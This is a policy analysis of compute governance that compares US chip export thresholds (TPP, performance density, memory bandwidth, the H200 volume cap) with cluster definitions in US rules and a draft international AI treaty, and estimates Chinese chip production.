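Clusters with more chips break down more often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and most came from faults in the chips or their memory. It would take about 110,000 H20s to match that cluster's arithmetic speed. If each H20 caused as many interruptions as an H100, the run would stop about every 28 minutes. Ordinary training stops whenever one chip fails, because every chip waits for the others. Pluralis avoided this by letting training continue when contributors dropped out, and its run survived 607 departures.

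Training is also limited by the order of its steps, because the chips must finish one update before starting the next. A developer with more chips therefore needs bigger batches to keep them busy, and beyond a certain size, bigger batches help less and less. Epoch AI puts this point at about 1.1 billion tokens for its hypothetical run over 23 sites, far above the 63 million that DeepSeek used. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data begins to limit training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the size of Grok 4's run. Larger batches might raise that limit.

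Software is a more immediate problem for Huawei's customers. Developers complain that its programming tools are unstable and poorly documented. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. But the software can improve, and Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to improve it.

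### How many weak chips can China make?

A weak chip's speed matters less if its maker can produce it in huge numbers, but Huawei can't yet. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the performance. Its total compute output would therefore be about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

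The full Epoch AI report breaks Huawei's 1.5 million chips down into 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 older 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters, so these add up to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to the report's figure of 880,000, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2 percent instead of about 1 percent if both companies' output is limited to their regular suppliers.

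The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei that year would raise this to about 11 million, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

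Other analysts worry more about the processors. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that Chinese factories can make advanced chips with older printing machines by exposing each wafer several times. The process is costly, and as few as 20 percent of the most advanced chips may work. Even so, they expect that China can print the 1.6 million processor dies Huawei wants in 2026, enough for about 800,000 Ascend 950 chips at two dies each. They call for tighter controls on the machines, but they too put China's capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's. If memory is the bottleneck, as Epoch AI finds, printing more dies won't raise output much until China makes more memory.

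The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result from deliberately generous assumptions. If Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, it would still produce only about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in the first year and 2 percent in the second, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei announced in September 2026 that the training version of its next chip would arrive three quarters early, but admitted that supply couldn't keep up.

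A small share of world output can still be a lot of compute for one model. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips worked on a single training run for 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, they would deliver about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times what was used to train Grok 4. This won't happen, because many developers share the chips, half the chips have slow memory, and users need chips to run finished models. Still, low production limits how many large runs and users China can support long before it rules out a single large run.

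For now, scarcity limits the total for chips, as Hafstad's cap was meant to do for uranium, but the scarcity may not last. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026.

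## Limits on each chip

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions mainly set limits on each chip, although buyers want to combine chips. Officials have revised the restrictions several times, partly because large numbers of permitted chips could substitute for forbidden ones.

### A limit on speed and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, wrote the first version of these limits. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, adding up both directions over all its connections. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Regulators would normally refuse the licence.

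The condition on links seems to have been a direct attempt to deal with aggregation. Chips that exchange data slowly are harder to use together, so a fast chip with slow links looked less worrying.

Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB per second. In 2023 it made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence, because each met only one of the two conditions. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls.

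DeepSeek could still train its V3 model on H800s, partly because the speed limit was set too high. Large training runs already use links between servers that are many times slower than the H800's links to other chips. To keep chips from working together at all, the limit would have to be far below the speed of an ordinary data-centre network.

### Performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the test on links, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times that limit.

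A limit on speed alone leaves an obvious gap, since a buyer who can't have one chip with a TPP of 8,000 can order two with 4,000. The Bureau wanted to prevent the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor silicon in square millimetres

The area includes all the processor dies made with modern transistors, along with the small memories built into them, but excludes the separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. For a data-centre chip going to China, the two measures combine like this:

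| TPP | No licence | Notify the Bureau first | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any density | | |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | | | Any density |

In the middle column, the exporter has to notify the Bureau 25 days ahead, which gives officials time to object.

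Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these rules came out, and it shows how they work:

1. Nvidia sells the H20 for data centres, so the table applies.
2. The chip does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 148 × 16 gives a TPP of 2,368. That is the second row.
3. Its processor die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9.
4. In the second row a density under 3.2 needs no licence.

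If the H20 had been 1.4 percent faster, it would have fallen in the third row, where its density of 2.9 would have required notification. The H100 has a density of 19.4.

### More silicon for the same work

Density, like enrichment, doesn't depend on quantity. Two H20s have twice the TPP and twice the silicon of one, so their density is still 2.9. A seller can't get under a density limit by cutting a fast chip into pieces, because each piece is as dense as the whole.

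A buyer can still combine chips that are under the limit, but this takes more silicon, because the area needed for a given total TPP is that total divided by the density. Matching one H100 at a density just under 3.2 takes more than 4,900 square millimetres, six times what the H100 uses. Matching it with H20s takes 6.7 chips, with about 5,400 square millimetres of silicon and 640 GB of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. The factory has to make all of that, and the buyer has to pay for it, house it and power it.

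The density limit makes aggregation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The Bureau acknowledged this in 2023, when it described the chips in its middle tier as usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". IFP reported in 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which are weaker than those chips, for more than $16 billion, or roughly $12,300 each. Measured by TPP, that order equals about 195,000 H100s, nearly 12 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. The order shows that firms of this size can afford several times as many chips to make up for weaker ones. It doesn't show how much they would have spent for training alone, because they probably wanted many of the H20s for running models, which the H20 does well.

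A chip with a TPP under 1,600 needs no licence at any density. But regulators calculate TPP and density for everything on a circuit board, so putting several small chips on one board doesn't avoid the limits. Each small chip needs its own board, and with it more memory, cabling and network equipment. In effect, the rule is a quantity threshold within a board, where performance is added up, and a quality threshold across boards, where it isn't. The Bureau drew this distinction when a company asked how the chip rule related to an older control on computers, replying that the chip rule is based on the performance of a single chip, while the formula for computers describes the aggregate performance of several.

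This makes the density limit similar to uranium's 20 percent line. A larger amount of uranium can make up for lower enrichment between about 6 and 20 percent, and adding chips helps however low their density is. The 2023 version of the rule had no equivalent of the cap on each country's total that Hafstad attached to his enrichment limit in 1954.

### Old chips and gaming chips

The density test was also meant to exclude chips the government did not want to control. CSET, which analysed more than 100 chips, thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 to cover weaker data-centre chips. On its own, that limit would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and the graphics chips in gaming computers. Older chips do fewer operations per square millimetre, so the density test excludes many of them.

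Gaming chips come from modern factories and can be very dense, so officials exempted them with a separate test based on purpose. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside the rule if its TPP is under 4,800, and above that the exporter only has to notify the Bureau. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip exceeded 4,800, so sending one to China required notification, although sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam required nothing. Nvidia later sold a slightly slower version in China with a TPP below 4,800.

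Deciding what a chip is for takes some judgment. According to CSET, officials and lawyers look at how the maker advertises it and whether it has features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. The Bureau had just removed the numerical test for the speed of a chip's links, but that speed still helped to indicate the chip's purpose.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary customers, and because gaming chips are awkward to combine in large numbers. Combining them is still possible to a degree. Pluralis trained a small language model mainly on consumer graphics cards, although nobody has trained a frontier model that way. The exemption relies on the cost and inconvenience of combining these chips, and better training software reduces both.

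### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Neither TPP nor density includes how fast a chip reads its memory. The 2022 test on links had also left out connections to memory. The H20 could therefore stay under the limits and still outperform an H100 on tasks limited by memory speed.

IFP estimates that the H20 outperforms the H100 by about 20 percent at inference (running a finished model). When the Bureau wrote its rules, inference was a minor part of building frontier models. Since then, developers have come to rely on it for reinforcement learning and to generate training data, and some models now use large amounts of compute to reason about each answer. IFP therefore proposed that the Bureau either restrict every data-centre chip packaged with a type of high-bandwidth memory that it already controls when the memory is sold separately, or add a limit on memory bandwidth. IFP considered the second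 option more flexible because officials could adjust the limit.

Shortly after IFP published this, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the H20 exports breached a restriction on chips for supercomputers, a rule about clusters. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, reported that Nvidia had taken a $5.5 billion loss. It argued that the government had gone too far, since Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with export rules. ITIF also described the H20 as comparable to the H100 but well behind Nvidia's newest chips, though the two are comparable only at reading memory, not at arithmetic.

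The fairness complaint is partly justified. Nvidia had twice redesigned its products to fit a published limit, and officials twice decided that the result was still too useful. In the A800 and H800, Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed and reduced the link speed. In the H20, it kept the fast memory and links and reduced the arithmetic speed. A chip has at least three properties that matter, and its designer can reduce whichever one the rule limits. With uranium, enrichment is by far the most important property for a weapon, and an owner can't make up for low enrichment by improving something inspectors don't measure.

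### Half of American sales

The administration relented later in 2025, first on the H20 and then on the much stronger H200 on December 8. The new policy took effect when the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, published it on January 15, 2026. The Bureau now judges some applications to export to China case by case instead of normally refusing them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second.

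The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB per second. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB per second. Exporters must report a chip's link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it.

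IFP had wanted a memory bandwidth threshold that would bring more chips under control. The new policy finally made memory bandwidth a criterion, but uses it to identify strong chips that the government may now approve. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats the two limits together as a rough proxy for a chip's usefulness in advanced training.

The policy also caps export volume. A company's total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped since the product's launch to customers in the United States for use there. If US customers have received two million units of a chip, Chinese customers may receive up to one million. This is the first quantity threshold in the chip rules that the government has put into practice, since it never enforced the country quotas it published in January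 2025.

With the cap, the chip rules have both parts of Hafstad's 1954 formula, a ceiling on strength and a limit on the total. But his cap was a fixed number of kilograms that covered everything a country held and shrank steeply as enrichment rose. The chip cap is 50 percent of each product's American sales, so it grows as those sales grow, and a second eligible chip brings a second allowance. The percentage is the same for the strongest eligible chip as for the weakest, and the cap doesn't count chips China already has or makes itself. A company gains little by designing a weaker chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H800, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero.

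### The criticism

*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) estimates that the cap would allow about one million H200s and perhaps another million H100s. McGuire calculates that one million H200s would add 250 percent to the AI compute that China would install in 2026 using only its own chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) puts the cap at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories.

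Both comparisons imply that China makes the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H200s a year. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. By that estimate, a million H200s would still roughly double the year's supply.

McGuire also describes the newly eligible chips as 13 times more powerful than what the rules allowed before, which is the ratio of the new 21,000 limit to the old 1,600 tier. The gap is smaller between the two chips that Chinese companies could actually have bought. An H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of an H20 and 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. His worry about precedent doesn't depend on the exact ratio. He calculates that if the government applied the same 50 percent formula to Nvidia's GB300 in 2027, China could receive 2.5 million of them and increase its new compute more than tenfold.

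The other main criticism is that officials can't enforce the conditions. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. McGuire doubts that a company could honestly promise this while high-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere. The exporter must also submit the Chinese buyer's procedures for keeping out military users, but McGuire points out that the likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. He thinks the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that any of these certifications was knowingly false. CNAS also calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

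These objections apply most strongly to the promises about who will use the chips and for what, because those concern what happens inside Chinese data centres after the sale. The rule's other parts are easier to verify. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before each shipment, and it can measure TPP and memory bandwidth. The volume cap requires only sales figures from a few large companies, which an auditor could check.

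ITIF (2025) made a case for the policy in December, before the rule came out. It argued that Beijing would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips, so the American ban had been helping Beijing achieve this. It also noted that the H200 belongs to a design family from 2022 that Nvidia has since replaced.

Later events fit that account of Beijing's wishes. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the Bureau had already approved some sales, so refused licences can't fully explain the small number. The Bureau doesn't seem to have been reluctant to approve them either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three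 people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Shipments have been far below the cap, so it has mattered little so far.

### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued another large rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 19. It is mostly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries, which concerns clusters rather than individual chips. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exports need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on, and it formally cancels the regulations behind the unenforced country quotas.

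The limits on each chip look much the same as before. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the new controls apply to chips in the existing legal category, which the Bureau defined by TPP and density in 2023. Neither the Bureau's summary of its changes nor the law firm's mentions any change to the H200 policy. TPP and density therefore still determine which chips need a licence, and the January limits determine which applications for China have a chance of approval. The new rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

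### Chips that could not join large groups

All of these rules leave buyers free to connect the chips. Manufacturers could instead design chips that work well alone or in small groups but cannot join large ones. These would be the closest counterpart to uranium enriched below 6 percent, which cannot sustain a fast chain reaction in any quantity.

Some chips already have limits on their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800 at the factory, which shows that a chipmaker can build such limits into a product and sell it in quantity. Many gaming chips have no fast links to other chips. Link speed also drops at the edge of each Nvidia rack, which creates a natural boundary, but customers can add as many racks as they like.

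Other designs are still proposals. One, often called a fixed set, would permanently group each chip with a few others. Chips would exchange data at full speed within the set but only slowly with anything outside it. The owner could run finished models or train small ones, but would gain little by connecting many sets. The Bureau showed interest in such ideas in 2023, when it asked the public for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers. No current rule requires or rewards such a design.

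The hard part is choosing the outside speed. Suppose a set could send data to the outside at only 10 megabits per second, about a hundredth as fast as the slow links in the DiLoCoX example. One exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters would take about five days, or 1.2 hours if the developer compressed the data a hundredfold. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips would be idle about 90% of the time. Ordinary text would pass easily, since 10 megabits per second is enough for about 300,000 tokens per second. Loading a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about six days, which an owner who rarely changed models might accept. The link would be far too slow for video and scientific data.

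Even that speed would not create a true floor, because a developer could exchange updates every 4,000 or 5,000 steps instead of every 500 and keep the chips busy, though the model would be somewhat worse. Nobody knows how much the methods will improve, so a limit that looks safe today might be too loose in a few years. A limit that allows a fixed set of chips with an ordinary internet connection would already be too loose for mid-sized models, as Covenant-72B showed with participants that each had about eight chips.

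The limit would also have to withstand the owner's attempts to remove it. Enriching uranium beyond 5 percent requires an enrichment plant, but a chip's owner can examine it for years with good equipment and a strong motive to remove the restriction. Once a chip has left the factory, the government has no easy way of knowing whether it still works as designed. IFP proposes that chips should at least be able to confirm which country they are in, by measuring how long signals take to reach known points. Chips with this ability would face lighter export rules, which would give makers a reason to include it. Lighter rules could also reward limits on networking, although IFP suggests them for location.

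A fixed set would restrict only work that needs many chips at once. Running a trained model takes just enough chips to hold it, and separate copies don't need to communicate, so an owner with a thousand sets could run a thousand times as many copies as an owner with one. Limits on networking would therefore slow the training of large models, but the total amount of AI work someone could do would still depend on how many chips they had.

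## Limits on each cluster

A limit on clusters counts chips together, so it is closer to the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) than any limit on single chips. The SQ is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, and a cluster limit could similarly be the number of chips that could finish a worrying training run in a practical time. Such a limit requires a rule for which chips belong to one cluster. US export law, a presidential order and a draft treaty each define this differently, and their limits range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

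### The supercomputer rule

The oldest of these definitions dates from October 2022, when the United States also set its first limits on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a control on items meant for a "supercomputer" in China. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, exporters need a licence for any item covered by US export law if they know the buyer will use it for such a machine. A chip weak enough to sell freely can therefore still need a licence because of the cluster it will join. Officials invoked this rule against the H20 chip in 2025.

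BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a combined theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 H100s meet either threshold. The volume is roughly that of 400 server racks standing side by side, and it can include the empty space between racks. One eight-chip H100 server in each of 400 racks would meet either threshold.

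This definition fits scientific computing better than AI. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions often need 64-bit precision, while developers train AI models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A chip can be very fast at 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but slow at 64-bit, so the number of chips needed to qualify as a supercomputer doesn't show how useful they are for AI.

The volume clause also makes the definition partly a quality threshold, because it depends on how much computing speed a fixed space contains. The same 3,000 chips might not meet the definition if they were spread across a much larger hall.

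Enforcement depends on what the exporter knows. Even if a buyer orders enough chips for a cluster of this size, the exporter can't see how the buyer will arrange them after delivery.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports instead of licences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) set three conditions, and a cluster had to meet all of them:

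1. The machines were in a single data centre.
2. Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
3. Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

At 16-bit precision, that speed takes about 101,000 H100s. But the order didn't specify a precision, and an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so about 51,000 would be enough at 8-bit precision. Chipmakers also quote a higher speed for chips that can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and using that figure could have halved the number again.

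In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). It excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but still did not specify a precision. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition about a single data centre. Some later accounts, including *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), attribute the higher figure to the order itself, which set the minimum at 100.

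Raising the required network speed excludes some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition brings in others. Suppose a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres, with a very fast link between them. Measured at 16-bit precision, neither site would have reached the order's limit, but under the proposed rule the two would have counted as one cluster above it.

The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the proposed rule as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

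### A limit of 16 chips

The lowest limit comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than humans to be catastrophic if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until it is safe. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

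The unit is the "covered chip cluster". A group of chips is covered if its combined speed exceeds that of 16 H100s, or if its combined memory exceeds theirs, which is 1,280 GB. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners network them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be a covered cluster.

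Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so an H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16. Using TPP removes the ambiguity about precision in the executive order.

| | US supercomputer definition | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposed rule | Draft treaty |
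|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in H100s | About 3,000 | About 51,000 to 101,000 | About 51,000 to 101,000 | More than 16 |
| Place | Within 41,600 cubic feet | One data centre | No condition | Same place, or |
| Network | Parts operate together as a system | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | over 25 Gbit/s, or working together |
| Memory | No condition | No condition | No condition | Alternative test: over 1,280 GB |
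| What follows | Export licence | Report to the government | Quarterly report | Declared and monitored site |
| Status | In force | Revoked | Never finalised | Proposal |

Whether a definition joins its conditions with "and" or "or" matters nearly as much as the numbers in it. The executive order covered a group of chips only if it met every condition, while the treaty covers a group that meets any one of its conditions on place and network.

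### Why so low

The treaty would also limit training runs, and the cluster limit is meant to support those limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

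The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. DeepSeek-V3 would have been at more than three times the ban's threshold, and Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, would have needed approval.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level of recent models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it and better methods will make future models stronger at the same FLOP. As a precedent, they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of existing warships.

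Inspectors would watch only the covered clusters, so anything smaller has to be too slow to break the ban. A group of 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could do this much in a year:

16 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

At that rate it would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation shows why the other two definitions couldn't support this ban:

| Cluster at the limit | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
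|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 years |
| US supercomputer definition, 3,000 H100s | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| Executive Order 14110, 101,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues make assumptions less favourable to their own limit. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years and 10^22 FLOP in about a week. They accept that anyone could do the smaller run unobserved, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The cluster limit does less to protect the limit on further training of older models, because on the same assumptions 16 H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

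Setting a cluster limit requires a training limit and a judgment about how long a forbidden run should take. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP last at least a year at 40 percent utilisation, the cluster limit would have to be about 80 H100s. For 10^26 FLOP it would be about 8,000. The executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet a cluster exactly at the order's threshold for reporting clusters could have finished such a run in about a month. Officials could learn from the cluster reports who owned the largest machines, but the reports couldn't stop anyone from doing a large run on a smaller one.

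Better algorithms also make any fixed limit less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast. At that rate, a cluster limit would be eight times too high after about two years, the same factor by which critics have wanted to cut the SQ. After three years, an equally strict version of Scher and colleagues' limit would be about 0.6 of an H100. Their treaty therefore also restricts research on AI methods, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

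They chose a limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce. They expect intelligence services to find data centres with 100,000 H100s easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The limit is already well below 100, and they say it might have to fall to 8.

The IAEA loosened its inspection goal when it faced a similar conflict. Scher and colleagues keep the strict number and suggest reaching it in stages, first covering clusters above 100,000 H100s and then those above 10,000. They compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where tests were hard to detect.

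### Where a cluster ends

The number of chips in a cluster depends on where its boundary is drawn, whereas amounts of uranium add up across locations. The IAEA draws boundaries between sites for its accounts, but it can move or merge them without changing the total. Ten laboratories that each hold a tenth of an SQ hold one SQ between them, but ten unconnected sites with 16 H100s apiece have 160 H100s in total and no covered cluster.

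Defining a cluster by location can make it too broad. A commercial data centre may house servers for hundreds of unrelated customers, and three university departments might each keep one eight-chip server in the same building. The treaty would treat each building as one cluster. This makes some sense, since somebody could connect the machines in an afternoon, but it means an owner's duties can depend on what other owners keep in the building.

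Network speed is also an awkward boundary because almost every computer can reach every other through the internet. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because connections outside data centres are slower than that. Developers have already trained models over ordinary internet connections, so the network speed clause alone would miss them. The clause about chips that work together would include them, wherever they were, but it is harder to inspect. Inspectors can see a building and measure a cable, but to apply this clause they have to find out what the chips are computing.

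The treaty also sets no numerical limit on how many small groups of chips a country may leave unmonitored. Owners may not combine these groups, move them to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training, and governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Nuclear safeguards are stricter because they cap the total amount of nuclear material each country can exempt. Scher and colleagues instead rely on tracking new chips from the factory, and they don't expect many unmonitored chips to remain.

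Rahman, who works at the same institute, concludes that sites below the limit could still be used together for a banned training run, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run.

### A second limit, on memory

Rahman's main proposal for the definition is to add a limit on memory, so that a site counts as a cluster if it has either more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. The current text of the treaty includes this test. Chips of equal speed can have very different amounts of memory, so under a limit on speed alone, some unregistered sites could hold much larger models than 16 H100s can.

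He estimates that the change would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Reaching the same model quality would then take about five times as many sites, and secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. These figures are rough because they come from a simulation he fitted to much smaller experiments. He doesn't think the limit would make such a run impossible, but more sites would need more staff, purchases and buildings, each of which gives investigators another chance to notice.

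Because either speed or memory can make a cluster covered, the limit is also harder to design around than the US limits on single chips. Fourteen H20s have only about twice the arithmetic speed of one H100, but their 1,344 GB of memory would make them a covered cluster.

The IAEA's effective kilogram combines amount and enrichment in one number. No similar measure works for speed and memory, because their relative importance depends on the task. Setting a separate limit on each avoids having to weigh one against the other, but each limit covers some owners whom the other would not.

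### The burden on ordinary users

Scher and colleagues argue that the limit would hardly affect private individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A gaming chip just under the US notification limit, a TPP of 4,800, counts as about 0.3 of an H100, so someone would need 53 of them in one place to exceed the speed limit.

Businesses and universities, however, could exceed both limits with a single standard server of eight Nvidia B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and has 192 GB of memory, so the server equals about 18 H100s in speed and has 1,536 GB of memory. The speed limit is equivalent to two standard servers of H100s, and each new generation of chips will put more ordinary equipment above it.

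Rahman proposes a memory limit of 1,280 GB and describes its burden as minimal, since research workstations and eight-chip servers with 640 GB would stay below it. A server with eight H100s would stay below the limit, but one with eight B200s would not. He also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which doesn't match the limit he proposes.

Rahman's limit counts only the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips, so it would exempt a film studio's graphics cards. The treaty refers to "accelerator memory" in general, so a studio with 60 graphics cards of 24 GB each, or 1,440 GB in total, would probably have to register even if its cards were old and slow. Rahman's narrower limit seems better here because it doesn't burden people whose machines would be poor at training large models.

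The treaty would also cover clusters that never run AI, on the view that no clear line separates AI chips from others. Any group of chips above the limit would need monitoring if its owner could use it for AI, including a weather service's few racks of graphics processors.

Registration would be more demanding than the quarterly reports the United States proposed in 2024. Governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared site. They would have to list the chips in it, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

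Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because many companies already rent computing power remotely. That argument is reasonable for a firm that uses its chips to run a chatbot, but weaker for a hospital that may not let patient data leave the building, or a factory whose machines have to keep working when the connection fails.

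## Limits on training runs and national totals

A limit on a training run counts all the arithmetic used to train one model, wherever the chips are. Two sites with 16 H100s each may fall outside a limit on clusters, but if they train one model together, their FLOP count toward the same total. A developer can't avoid the limit by using slower chips or more buildings, so limits on training runs deal with aggregation better than any limit on chips or clusters. However, lawmakers must decide which computation to count, and the same number of FLOP produces a stronger model every year.

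### What the laws add up

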